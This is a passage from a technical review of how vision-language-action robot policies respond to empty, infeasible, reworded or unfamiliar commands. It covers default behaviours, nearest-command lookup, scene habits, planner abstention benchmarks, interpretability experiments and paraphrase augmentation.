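These results are unsurprising, because the demonstrations pair every command with movement. Developers who also remove the stationary steps within demonstrations have a good reason to do so.

*OpenVLA* (2024) filtered the LIBERO demonstrations to remove steps in which the hand barely moved or turned and the gripper didn't change. Without this filter, the policy learned to copy those steps and could freeze indefinitely in certain states.

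A policy that chooses one action at a time from the current image can freeze because staying still leaves the image essentially unchanged, so the next choice is based on nearly the same input. If the policy stays still with probability p at each step, it waits 1/(1 − p) steps on average before it moves, or 20 steps when p is 0.95. If it always takes the most likely action and that action is to stay still, it never moves again.

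An earlier system that learned to play Minecraft by imitation had the same problem. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that 35% of human players' actions were to do nothing, whereas the imitating policy often did nothing more than 95% of the time. Removing only runs of three or more inactive frames worked slightly better than removing every inactive frame.

Keeping these pauses probably wouldn't teach a robot to decline commands, though. They occur while the demonstrator is carrying out a valid command, so a policy could learn from them when to pause during a task, but not to stay still when a command is empty. To teach that, the training data would need to pair empty or infeasible commands with staying still. Jang and colleagues tested three safeguards, one of which was adding such examples for empty and irrelevant text. This stopped the robot from completing tasks when given that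 text, which supports this explanation.

In RL, the designer can include infeasible commands without demonstrating a response to them. In the environment of *MAGELLAN* (2025), built for agents that choose their own goals, 80% of the possible goals are impossible in the current scene. The goal may be to grasp a rabbit when the scene has none, or to "grow" a desk. Other goals are impossible for less obvious reasons. Raising a carnivore requires a herbivore, and raising a herbivore requires a plant, so the agent can't raise a carnivore if the scene has no plant for the herbivore.

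Including such goals in training doesn't by itself teach an agent to decline them, because a command that never earns reward doesn't, on average, push the agent towards stopping. The agent in *MAGELLAN* also has to avoid wasting practice on impossible goals, whereas a household robot has to respond to a user who has already asked for one. None of the robot-arm experiments above tested a policy trained by RL, so they don't show how often such a policy would act on an infeasible command. But if a policy already starts acting on every command, further RL on feasible commands alone wouldn't discourage it from doing so.

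### Planners that respond in words

Some robots use a vision-language model (VLM) as a planner. It reads the user's request and decides what the robot should do, then another system moves the arm. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested whether such planners recognise when they should abstain, by declining or asking for clarification. It distinguished eight reasons for abstaining. The last column gives the average rate at which six planners abstained.

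| Reason | Example | Test instructions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks | 420 | 2.6% |
| Underspecified request | "Move that over there", with no gesture | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
| Physical impossibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
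| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?", with no sense of smell | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 957 | 11.6% |

To build the test, Yeke and colleagues took 250 images from each of five robotics and first-person vision datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image with their properties, along with some absent objects that would be surprising in such a scene. The researchers then used fixed rules to find problems, such as two bowls of the same colour, and templates to turn these into 6,069 instructions. They can therefore trace why each instruction should lead to abstention, but any mistake in the object list carries over to the test.

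Each planner received an image and an instruction and described what it would do. GPT-5.4 Mini then classified each response as acting or abstaining, and agreed with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall abstention rate, at 39.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 26.4% and Llama 4 Maverick at 18.8%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which is designed for robots, abstained 16.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B 9.2%. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate fell from 14.2% without reasoning to 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting.

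When GPT-5.4 should have abstained but didn't, its most common mistake was to choose one of several possible targets without asking. This is sometimes reasonable, because a user who wants a wooden block and doesn't care which one would find the question a nuisance. Yeke and colleagues also found 430 responses in which GPT-5.4 invented a specific object that wasn't in the image, which is much harder to excuse.

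The planners' prompt also lowered their scores. It called for a description of what they would do to complete the task, without mentioning that they could decline. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, adding explicit permission to abstain and a list of reasons raised Gemini Robotics ER's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8%. This suggests that it could recognise many of the problems, or at least that the new prompt made it much more likely to decline. The test can't distinguish these explanations well, because every instruction calls for abstention and a planner that declined everything would score 100%.

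A policy that controls the arm directly has no comparable way to decline. The planner can write "which block?", but the policies that Jang and colleagues tested output only movements, so the closest they can come to declining is to output near-zero movements. They also respond differently to added text. When Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" before the command, another of their three safeguards, none of the six checkpoints stayed still. The planners' abstention rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a robot arm would stop.

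Combining a planner with a policy can make a bad request harder to detect. If a user says "move that over there", the planner may output a guess such as "put the bowl on the plate", which is an ordinary, feasible command. Even a policy that rejected every infeasible command would then accept it.

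## Why many unseen commands lead to the same behaviour

Users can type any sentence they like, but a robot trained on ten tasks has only about ten practised behaviours. If it responds to many different unseen commands with one or a few of these, its responses have collapsed. At least three patterns can produce a collapse:

| Pattern | What determines the behaviour | Response to "turn on the television" |
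|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | A preference left over from training | Put the bowl on the plate, as for "the sky is blue" |
| Nearest command | The training instruction most like the text | Turn on the stove |
| Scene habit | The task that training paired with the scene | Whatever task is usual in that scene |

An experiment in a single scene cannot distinguish a fixed default from a scene habit, because both produce the same behaviour for every unseen text. The experimenter has to vary the scene as well as the text to separate them.

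### Evidence for the three patterns

The robot's first movements provide some of the best evidence for a fixed default. Jang and colleagues gave a policy two different texts with the same image and random noise, then measured the distance between the resulting action chunks. For their fine-tuned GR00T, the median distance from the actions for the empty string was 0.23 for "do something", 0.18 for "xxx" and 2.67 for a normal instruction. Changing only the random noise gave distances of at most 1.18 in 95% of cases, so GR00T hardly distinguished between the three uninformative inputs. π0.5 was less uniform. Its responses to "xxx" and the empty string differed by more than the noise level in 34% of episodes.

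Requests that resemble training instructions better fit the pattern in which a policy carries out the most similar command from its training. When Jang and colleagues asked for absent objects, each request led to the same pattern of outcomes in all four of their fine-tuned versions of GR00T, so the wording seems to have influenced which wrong task the robot did.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* to distinguish a response to the command from a habit tied to the scene. They used scenes from LIBERO's Object suite and gave the robot the training instruction for a different object in the same scene. That object was not where it had been in its own demonstrations, so the gripper could go to three places: the usual position of the scene's usual target, the requested object's position in training, or the requested object itself. They recorded where the gripper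 first closed. TurboVLA is another compact VLA, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens.

| Policy | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old spot | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

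OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly repeated the behaviour they had learned for the scene, whatever the command. The three π policies responded to the command, but by going to a location they remembered from training. The requested object was the first thing grasped in only two of the 1,000 episodes. The instructions were familiar and only their combination with the scene was new, so the test shows how these policies select a target but not how they respond to new words.

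Other studies found that policies can repeat the behaviour they learned for a scene when the instruction is changed or removed. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), two models received an empty instruction in Object scenes. OpenVLA-OFT lifted the scene's original target in 90% of episodes, and OpenWAM, a world action model like Fast-WAM, did so in 92%. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a policy trained to put a named fruit on a plate. It still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes after a swap such as "pear" to "peach". *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from outside LIBERO, in which a policy told to fetch the largest food item reached for the bag of chips named in the scene's training instruction.

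The results for π0.5 conflict. Jang and colleagues report that *Encoded but Not in Control* tested four policies, including π0.5, on Object scenes with instructions that named a different object. The policies went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. In Zhang and colleagues' episodes, π0.5 went to the original target's place only 18% of the time. The difference may come from the checkpoints or the choice of scenes, and it is a reason not to treat a scene habit as a fixed property of a model.

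### A worked example

A very small policy can produce all three patterns. The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from a real robot.

Suppose there are three training commands, each with its own correct behaviour. The vector for command i is

eᵢ = u + vᵢ

where u is the part that all commands share and vᵢ is the part that belongs only to command i. All these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. For a command l, the policy gives behaviour k the score

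zₖ = wₖ · e(l) + bₖ

and a softmax turns the three scores into probabilities.

Training starts with all weights at zero, and each update adds a multiple of a training command's vector to the weights, so they stay at zero in any direction that no training command contains. Suppose training ends with wₖ = cₖeₖ and bₖ = cₖ, where the strengths c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 6.5, 6 and 5.9. The strengths might differ because training sampled the first command more often. The bias bₖ equals the strength because it acts as the weight on an input that is always 1. Real updates also lower the scores of the wrong behaviours, but if they lower them equally, the probabilities are the same, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores.

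For a training command, the correct behaviour scores 3cᵢ and each of the others scores 2cₖ. The policy chooses correctly with probabilities of 99.9%, 99.1% and 98.8%, so its behaviour on training commands shows no problem.

Now take an unseen command whose own part is perpendicular to everything in training. Only the shared part and the bias contribute, so the scores are 2cₖ:

| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
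|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 13 | 12 | 11.8 |
| Probability | 60% | 22% | 18% |

Every command of this kind gets the same three probabilities, whatever it means. A policy that always picks the most likely behaviour therefore picks behaviour 1 every time. A small difference in strength causes this, though it has almost no effect on the training commands.

Further training that tripled all three strengths would raise the policy's confidence from 60% to 93%, closer to the roughly 99% it has on its training commands, so low confidence is not a reliable warning.

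The nearest-command pattern appears when the new command's own part overlaps with that of a training command. If the overlap with command 3 is o, behaviour 3 scores 11.8 + 5.9o. This is higher than behaviour 1's score once o exceeds about 0.2, and at an overlap of 0.5 the policy chooses behaviour 3 81% of the time.

The model develops a scene habit if each training command has its own scene and the input includes a scene part of length 1. With the same strengths, an unrelated sentence in scene 3 leads to behaviour 3 with a probability of 99%. Command 1 in scene 3 leads to behaviour 1 with a probability of 86%, because the command's strength is slightly greater than the scene's. If the squared length of the scene part were 1.5 instead of 1, the same input would lead to behaviour 3 with a probability of 76%. A modest difference in how strongly a network represents images and text could therefore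 make a policy like OpenVLA-OFT behave differently from one like π0, even if both learned from the same demonstrations.

### How a slight preference becomes a completed task

The example policy makes one choice, but a robot makes many in each episode. If the robot chose afresh between three tasks every time, it would keep switching between them. However, real policies often complete one task even when the command is empty.

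*Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies* (2026) offers an explanation. It proves that once a policy has committed to a task, the imitation loss is the same whether or not the policy reads its instruction. This is the vision shortcut, limited to part of an episode. At the start of an episode in LIBERO's Goal kitchen, the image is consistent with ten tasks. Once the hand is holding the wine bottle, the image alone nearly identifies the task, so training does not reward the policy for continuing to use the command. In one example from the paper, a robot received a new instruction partway through but still carried the old object to the plate.

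The first few movements can therefore determine which task the policy does for the whole episode. This would also explain why GR00T, given an empty command from the same starting state, often did a different task when only the random noise changed. The noise affects the first movements, and the policy then continues with whichever task those movements started.

### Drift towards a constant

The fixed default in the example comes from the parts of the policy that don't depend on what is distinctive about the command. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar effect in much larger networks. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to approach a constant. That constant was often close to the best answer a network could give without seeing its input:

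f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct output for training example i, and L is the training loss. For a classifier trained in the usual way, f* is the set of class frequencies in the training data. For a network trained to minimise squared error, f* is the average of the yᵢ.

Kang and colleagues tested image networks on blurred, noisy or differently styled pictures, and a text network on product reviews by new users. In some of the image networks, they found that unfamiliar inputs produced internal signals that aligned poorly with the learned weights, so the signals shrank from layer to layer. The bias terms then dominated the output, and the biases alone gave roughly f*. Kang and colleagues also proved a version of the shrinking effect for a simplified type of network.

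When a robot receives a strange command, the camera image is still familiar. The corresponding constant would be the best prediction from the image alone, which is the average over the training commands that occur in that scene:

π̄(a | s) = Σₖ P(lₖ | s) π(a | s, lₖ)

In an Object scene with a single task, this average is just that task's behaviour, so drift towards a constant would look like a scene habit. In the Goal kitchen, the average is an even mixture of ten tasks. If π0.5 drifted towards that mixture when given no command, it would put the bowl on the plate in about 20 of 200 episodes, but it did so in 119.

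The mix of tasks in the training data may explain part of the difference. Of the 40 tasks in the four suites, 11 end with the bowl on the plate: all ten Spatial tasks and one Goal task. Without a command, π0.5, Evo-1 and Fast-WAM most often put the bowl on the plate, and as far as Jang and colleagues could determine, all three were trained on all four suites. NVIDIA's GR00T checkpoint for the Goal suite most often went to the top of the cabinet. If a policy only partly distinguishes the Goal kitchen from the Spatial scenes, how often each outcome appears in the whole dataset could influence its default behaviour. This would explain why the three policies prefer the plate, but not the full strength of that preference. It also wouldn't explain SmolVLA, which was trained on the same four suites but went to the stove.

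Kang and colleagues' findings may not carry over to policies, because they tested only classifiers and regressors and left imitation learning, Q-learning and policy gradients for future work. They also found exceptions. When they added speckled noise to photographs, a network that estimated people's ages moved further from the constant and predicted higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input that contains a familiar cue can push the output towards a particular answer instead of the average. "Turn on the television" may similarly activate features that the policy learned from "turn on the stove".

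The constant also depends on what the network learns to predict. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each label of an image: +1 for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is lower than the 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions move towards these averages will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never did.

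The same arithmetic applies to a robot that learns the value of ten equally common tasks. If doing the wrong task carries no penalty, each task has an average value of 0.1, which is higher than the value of zero for stopping, so the robot would still act by default. An imitation policy has no average values to compare, and its default output consists only of movement if its demonstrations never pair a command with staying still.

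### How similar the commands' vectors are

In the worked example, any two commands have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because half of each squared vector is shared. If the shared part has length g instead of 1, the similarity becomes

g² / (g² + 1)

so at g = 3 it is 0.9. Such close clustering doesn't create a default by itself. If all the strengths were equal, an unseen command would still give each behaviour the same probability. But clustering magnifies small inequalities. At g = 3, an unseen command gives behaviour k a score of 10cₖ, so a difference in strength of only 0.1 produces a difference in score of 1, enough to make one of two behaviours nearly three times as likely as the other.

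Similarity between sentence vectors is also a poor guide to which commands a policy will treat alike, because later layers can learn to separate vectors that are close together. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found a possible example in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, which studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 moments from demonstrations of the Long suite. They altered the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, substituting more general words, reversing directions (such as "left" for "right"), naming random absent objects, and deleting the text.

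They wanted to know which layers carry the instruction's influence on the movement. Activation patching measures this directly, in three steps:

1. Run the policy on the original instruction and save the internal signals of each layer.
2. Run it on the altered instruction and measure the error in its predicted movement, using the original demonstration as the target.
3. Repeat the second run with one layer's signals replaced by the saved ones, and measure how much the error changes.

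A large change shows that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement. Activation patching takes a separate run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi relied mainly on attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients. They used activation patching to check the estimates on some layers. The estimates closely matched the activation patching results for GR00T (correlation 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09).

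Reversing a direction had some of the largest estimated effects in GR00T, yet it hardly changed the overall arrangement of the policy's internal signals. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words for directions have very similar vectors and that the policy is highly sensitive to small differences between them. This remains a hypothesis, because their measure compares the pattern of similarities across many inputs inside the action generator, not the distance between the vectors for "left" and "right".

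In GR00T, naming a random absent object, which makes the command infeasible, had almost the same estimated effect as using a synonym or a more general word for the real object. If the policy had detected that the object was missing, the effect should have been different. This fits the finding that GR00T still performed some familiar task when commands named absent objects.

The study can't show which task the robot would have done, because it included no complete episodes and scored every prediction against the original demonstration. The Long suite also leaves little for the command to determine. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what a negative effect means, so the sizes of the effects are more reliable than their signs.

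### Looking up a familiar movement

Chen, Hou and colleagues propose that many failures come from a form of lookup. They contrast two idealised policies. A grounded policy works out what the command refers to, r(l), and finds it in the current scene with a function g:

π_ground(a | s, l) = π(a | g(s, r(l)))

A lookup policy finds the nearest training instruction and carries out the movement that goes with it:

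π_lookup(a | s, l) = π(a | k(l)), where k(l) = argminⱼ d(f(l), f(lⱼ))

In the second formula, f turns an instruction into a vector, d measures the distance between two vectors, and k(l) is the index of the training instruction nearest to l. The scene s doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

The demonstrations can't distinguish the two policies if each instruction always comes with nearly the same movement. In flow matching, the network predicts the direction a − a₀ from a blend a_τ of the demonstrated movement a and noise a₀. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average direction given everything the network can see:

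v* = E[a − a₀ | a_τ, τ, s, l]

If k(l) already determines the movement almost completely, knowing the scene adds almost nothing to the prediction:

E[a − a₀ | a_τ, τ, s, l] ≈ E[a − a₀ | a_τ, τ, k(l)]

A lookup policy can reach nearly the same loss as a grounded one. For example, if the plate is always in the same place, "find the plate" and "go to the usual place" lead to the same demonstration. More demonstrations of this kind don't help, because both policies fit them about equally well. Rewarding success doesn't help either if the two policies act the same way in every training scene.

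The lookup formula describes a policy that replays fixed movements, which is a deliberate exaggeration. Objects in LIBERO shift slightly between episodes, so such a policy would often miss them. Chen, Hou and colleagues argue that the command selects a familiar type of movement and the policy then uses vision to adjust it.

### What the robots did in 381 altered episodes

To test this, Chen, Hou and colleagues changed the command, the scene or both in 381 episodes with π0.5. An annotator watched each recording and compared it with the original task, the changed task and the other trained tasks.

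| Suite | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture of tasks | Changed task, fully or nearly | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| Object | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Goal | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

The robot followed familiar behaviour in 69% of the episodes and behaved incoherently in only 4%. Excluding the 90 episodes with changes that left the familiar behaviour largely suitable, such as moving the target by 10 cm, raises the 69% to 87%. A second annotator labelled 117 of the recordings and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T N1.7 also mostly followed familiar behaviour (73%), but it was incoherent more often (13%).

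The 200 episodes in which the robot did the original task are consistent with both lookup and a scene habit. Lookup would lead to the original task because an edited command usually still resembles the original command more than any other, and a scene habit would lead to it too. But a scene habit can't explain the 44 Goal episodes in which the robot did another trained task. When the researchers changed several parts of a Goal command at once, π0.5 did another trained task in 21 of 30 episodes and the requested one in none.

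Nine episodes in the Object suite show that vision still guided the robot's movement. The researchers left the command unchanged, put another object in the target's usual place and moved that object by 10 cm. In all nine, the robot adjusted to the new position and picked up the wrong object. It could evidently see and reach for the object, but it had chosen it based on its location rather than the name in the command.

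### Reading and replacing the internal state

Chen, Hou and colleagues also tested whether they could detect the selected task inside the policy. They took 45 Goal episodes in which π0.5 had done another trained task. For each episode, they paired the same camera image with each of the ten training instructions and recorded the internal state that the action generator receives. They then ranked the ten states by similarity to the state under the altered command.

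When the instructions were ranked by the policy's own measure of similarity, the task the robot did came first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Ranking by shared words alone put it first in only 22. The nearest-command account therefore works better with the policy's measure than with surface wording. But all these episodes were chosen because the robot had switched to another trained task, so the result doesn't show how often the account explains behaviour in general.

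In a second experiment, on Object scenes, the researchers replaced the policy's internal state every time it chose its actions. They computed the replacement from a different task's starting image and instruction. π0.5 ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 when they left the state alone. GR00T did so in 121 of 200. Neither policy ever completed the other task.

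The replacement state clearly influences where the arm goes, but it contained the other task's image as well as its instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that language caused the effect. The replacement also cut the action generator off from the live camera images, which may be why no task was completed. A later test on recordings from a real robot arm separated the two inputs. Swapping only the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, while swapping only the visual part did so in about a fifth.

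### Two routes from the command to the arm

Zhang and colleagues found that a single command can push π0.5 towards both the right object and the wrong place. Information from the command can reach the action generator through the parts of the network that process the image (the grounding route) or go straight to it (the direct route). The researchers blocked each route in scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another, and counted how often the gripper first closed on the requested object.

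| Routes available to π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Both | 29 |
| Direct route only | 0 |
| Grounding route only | 64 |
| Neither | 4 |

The grounding route helped the robot find the object, but the direct route sent it back to the object's old location. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. Both routes lead to the same location in those scenes, so normal tests can't reveal the conflict.

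π0 also returned to the old place, but for a different reason. Blocking the direct route didn't help it at all. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the object's name drew the network's attention to the object in the image after they had moved it. In π0.5, the attention on the moved object was 6.4 times the average over the image, while in π0 it was slightly below average. π0.5 seems to locate the object and then usually goes elsewhere, whereas π0 doesn't seem to connect the name with the moved object in the first place. *Encoded but Not in Control* similarly concludes that information about the named target can often be recovered from inside a policy even when it fails to redirect the arm.

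Some methods amplify the difference between a policy's predictions with and without the command, to make the policy follow language. When Zhang and colleagues applied one such method to π0.5, it reached the relocated alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 episodes, compared with 21 without the method. It mostly grasped the butter that was now in the soup's old place, because amplifying the whole command also strengthened the learned link between the command and that location. Their own method strengthens the effect of the grounding route and removes that of the direct route. Across the Object scenes with swapped positions, it raised the rate of reaching the right object from 22.0% to 52.6% without further training, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell by 1.5 points.

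### Predictions that would separate the explanations

None of the three patterns explains all the results, even for one policy. π0.5 usually puts the bowl on the plate when it has no command, switches to other trained tasks when a Goal command changes, and sometimes goes to the scene's usual target on Object. The worked example suggests that these behaviours are compatible, because the same weights can produce a default for text that resembles nothing in training, a lookup for text that partly resembles a training instruction, and a scene habit where the image is informative enough.

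The explanations still make different predictions:

| Change | Fixed default | Nearest command | Scene habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unseen text, same scene | Same behaviour | Depends on the nearest instruction | Same behaviour |
| Same unseen text, another training scene | Same behaviour, if possible | Same behaviour, if possible | The new scene's usual task |
| One task made more common in training | Default shifts towards that task | No change | No change if each scene keeps its own task |

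Researchers have already run experiments similar to the first two changes. The third would be the most useful for deciding between a default and a lookup. Even "xxx" has a nearest training instruction, so a robot that responds to all nonsense with the same task might be using a default or might be finding the same neighbour each time. Suppose researchers retrained a policy with five times as many demonstrations of "turn on the stove" and left the text encoder unchanged. If the robot then began turning on the stove in response to nonsense, a strict lookup could not explain it, because the distances between instructions would not have changed. None of the studies above included this experiment.

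It would be equally informative for RL, since all the robot policies in these tests learned by imitation. The worked example applies to both imitation and RL, because policy-gradient updates also add multiples of the training commands' vectors to the weights. In RL, however, the strength of a behaviour depends on both how often its command came up and how often the behaviour earned reward. So an easy task that the policy succeeded at early in training would be a likely default, even if every command had been equally common.

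## How much variety of wording training needs

Most of the policies described so far saw only one wording of each task in training, so training didn't teach them to treat "turn on the stove" and "switch on the stove" alike. Paraphrase augmentation, which adds more wordings of each command to the training data, nearly eliminated the performance drop from rewording in one careful experiment but left large drops in another. The published results don't establish a general rule for how many wordings a policy needs.

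### How paraphrase augmentation works

Li and colleagues prepared paraphrases of LIBERO's commands and used them in four steps:

1. A language model wrote ten candidates per task in each of five styles: free rephrasing, synonyms, new sentence structure, typos and a conversational tone.
2. A second language model checked that each candidate kept the meaning of the original command, and a sentence encoder removed candidates whose vectors were too different from the original's.
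3. During training, a paraphrase took the place of the command, while the demonstrated actions stayed the same.
4. The conversational paraphrases stayed out of training, so that a test could show whether the policy had learned more than a longer list of strings.

The second language model caught 115 of the 118 rejected candidates. One of them told the robot to drop an object instead of placing it. Its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the original's, so the encoder alone would have accepted it. The later human review showed that the check was still imperfect. In training, a bad paraphrase can teach the policy to ignore a real difference in meaning.

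If Wₖ is the set of wordings for task k, and each is equally likely, the imitation objective becomes

J_aug(π) = (1/K) Σₖ (1/|Wₖ|) Σ_{l ∈ Wₖ} E[ Σₜ −log π(aₜ | sₜ, l) ]

The expectation is still over the demonstrations for task k. In RL, the policy would receive a wording l from Wₖ but would still be rewarded for reaching the goal of the original command lₖ.

A policy trained only on "turn on the stove" can fit its data by relying on any of the four words. If the training data also pairs "switch on the stove" and "light the stove" with the same actions, the policy can no longer rely on the verb, which pushes it towards what the sentences have in common.

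### A controlled test with 210 phrasings

Li and colleagues started with the OpenVLA policy for the Spatial suite, which lost 38.0 points when a paraphrase replaced the training instruction. They gave it 2,000 more steps of imitation training on the same demonstrations, with 21 paraphrases for each of the ten tasks. To separate the effect of the paraphrases from that of the extra training, they gave a control policy the same number of extra steps with only the original commands.

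| Policy | Training instruction | Paraphrases used in training | Withheld paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The augmented policy scored 2.0 points higher with a paraphrase than with the training instruction, well within the margin of error. The control still lost 32.0 points. A repeat with a different random seed gave changes of −2.0 points for the augmented policy and −36.8 for the control, so the variety of wording accounts for the gap between them.

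The extra training was also short, taking about 23 minutes on one GPU at 0.7 seconds per step. With eight samples per step, the policy trained on 16,000 samples, or about 76 for each phrasing.

The benefit extended to wordings outside training. The withheld paraphrases were somewhat easier than the others, judging by scores before the extra training, but the augmented policy still scored 27.2 points higher than the control on them. It had not trained on typos either, yet the drop in score from typos and irregular capitals shrank from 28.8 points to 6.8.

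The same language model wrote all the paraphrases and kept the objects' names, so the experiment doesn't show whether this transfer extends to requests written by people or to new names such as "cooktop". New names caused most of the performance loss in Kim and colleagues' tests.

### Checking that the policy still reads its command

A policy could also become insensitive to wording by ignoring its instruction. Li and colleagues ruled this out with the wrong-instruction probe. When the augmented policy received another task's instruction, it completed the original task in only 2.8% of episodes, compared with 2.4% before the extra training, and its language share was still 97%.

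After the same training on the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't identify the task, a paraphrase lowered success by 4.0 points, compared with 36.8 before. It lowered the control's success by 43.6 points. The augmented policy never completed the original task when given another task's instruction.

The stronger OpenVLA-OFT had less room to improve. On Goal, training on paraphrases raised its success with paraphrases from 89.6% to 96.8%. Its success with the training instruction fell from 100% to 96.8%, but the control's success fell by almost as much, so the drop probably came from the extra training rather than the paraphrases.

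Li and colleagues also tried a more direct method, which adds a penalty when the policy's action probabilities differ between a paraphrase and the original command. The penalty gave no measurable improvement over training on the paraphrases alone.

On paraphrases that the human reviewer thought had changed the task, the augmented policy's success at the original task fell by only 1.9 points, while the control's fell by 40.2. The reviewer may have been too strict, or the policy may have learned to overlook real differences between requests. The wrong-instruction probe can't distinguish between these explanations, because it uses ten familiar instructions that are easy to tell apart.

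### Twenty paraphrases per command

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, used a similar number of paraphrases with a much smaller policy, which has 0.9 billion parameters and learned by imitation. They wrote 20 paraphrases for each of 40 commands and replaced the original with a paraphrase 80% of the time. Some paraphrases renamed objects, such as "cooktop" for "stove".

To measure the effect of paraphrases, they trained a version without them and tested it on the Spatial part of LIBERO-Plus. Success with rewritten commands fell from 86.9% to 74.6%, while results for the benchmark's six other kinds of alteration hardly changed. The language test has roughly 340 episodes, so chance variation in the test alone could shift the 12.3-point difference by about six points either way. Each version was also trained only once.

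The full model trained for twice as long. Its results show that 20 paraphrases per command can be enough on one suite and too few on another. LIBERO-Plus has five difficulty levels for its rewritten commands, and the last column covers the hardest.

| Suite | Original commands | All rewritten commands | Hardest rewritten commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.4% | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| Object | 100.0% | 89.8% | 91.8% |
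| Goal | 98.6% | 83.7% | 66.5% |
| Long | 92.0% | 68.9% | 42.5% |

The drop on Long is surprising, because the scene usually identifies the task there. The best of the larger policies that Lee and colleagues compared scored 94.8% on the same rewritten commands. The researchers suggest that a small model performs poorly when a long task and unfamiliar wording occur together.

CoTinyVLA's design may also contribute. The model writes a plan in words based on the command at the start of an episode, and its later actions depend on this plan. When Lee and colleagues replaced the plan with an empty or contradictory one, success fell by 40 to 45 points. A misread command could therefore cause a failure even when the scene alone contains enough information.

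### Robustness that rose until about 24 templates

Only one of these studies varied the number of wordings. *In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built on OpenVLA-OFT, that gives the policy a written description of the scene. An object detector and a depth estimator locate the gripper and the objects named in the command. The system then adds a sentence to the policy's input, for example that the mug is to the right of the gripper and farther away. It adds these sentences only at certain moments, such as when the gripper opens or closes.

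Yang and colleagues reworded these descriptions but kept the commands' usual wording in training. Each description came from exact measurements, so a program could check the rewordings. It read the positions and depths from each reworded sentence and discarded the sentence if they didn't match the measurements.

The researchers repeated the imitation stage with 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 templates for each set of measurements. Success with the original commands was close to its maximum with only a few templates. Success with paraphrased commands and new object names kept rising until about 24 templates and then levelled off. A separate comparison gives the size of the effect:

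| Wording of the descriptions | Original commands | Paraphrased commands |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 95.8% | 77.2% |
| Varied | 97.4% | 94.6% |

It's not obvious why varied descriptions should help with varied commands. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy learns to interpret spatial language instead of memorising a string. The policy may instead learn to rely on the descriptions. If the detector recognises a new name for the mug, the policy can use the description to work out where to reach, even if it can't interpret the command. In that case, the figure of 24 would apply only to policies that receive such descriptions.

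### Why these numbers are not a threshold

The three studies used similar numbers: 21 paraphrases per task, 20 per command and 24 templates per description. These numbers don't show that training needs about 20 wordings, because Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each used only one number, and five or ten paraphrases might have worked as well. Yang and colleagues varied the number, but for a different kind of text.

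The number of wordings that are useful in training also depends on how they differ. Suppose a command has a verb, an object and a destination, each with five possible wordings, and training uses 20 sentences drawn at random from the 125 possible ones, with repeats allowed.

| What has to appear in training | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| A particular word | 98.8% |
| A particular pair of words | 55.8% |
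| A particular whole sentence | 14.8% |

Twenty sentences are almost certainly enough to include any given word, which helps if the policy can learn each part of a sentence separately, but they cover very few of the possible wordings if it has to memorise whole sentences. Twenty sentences that differ only in politeness would not teach it a new word for the stove.

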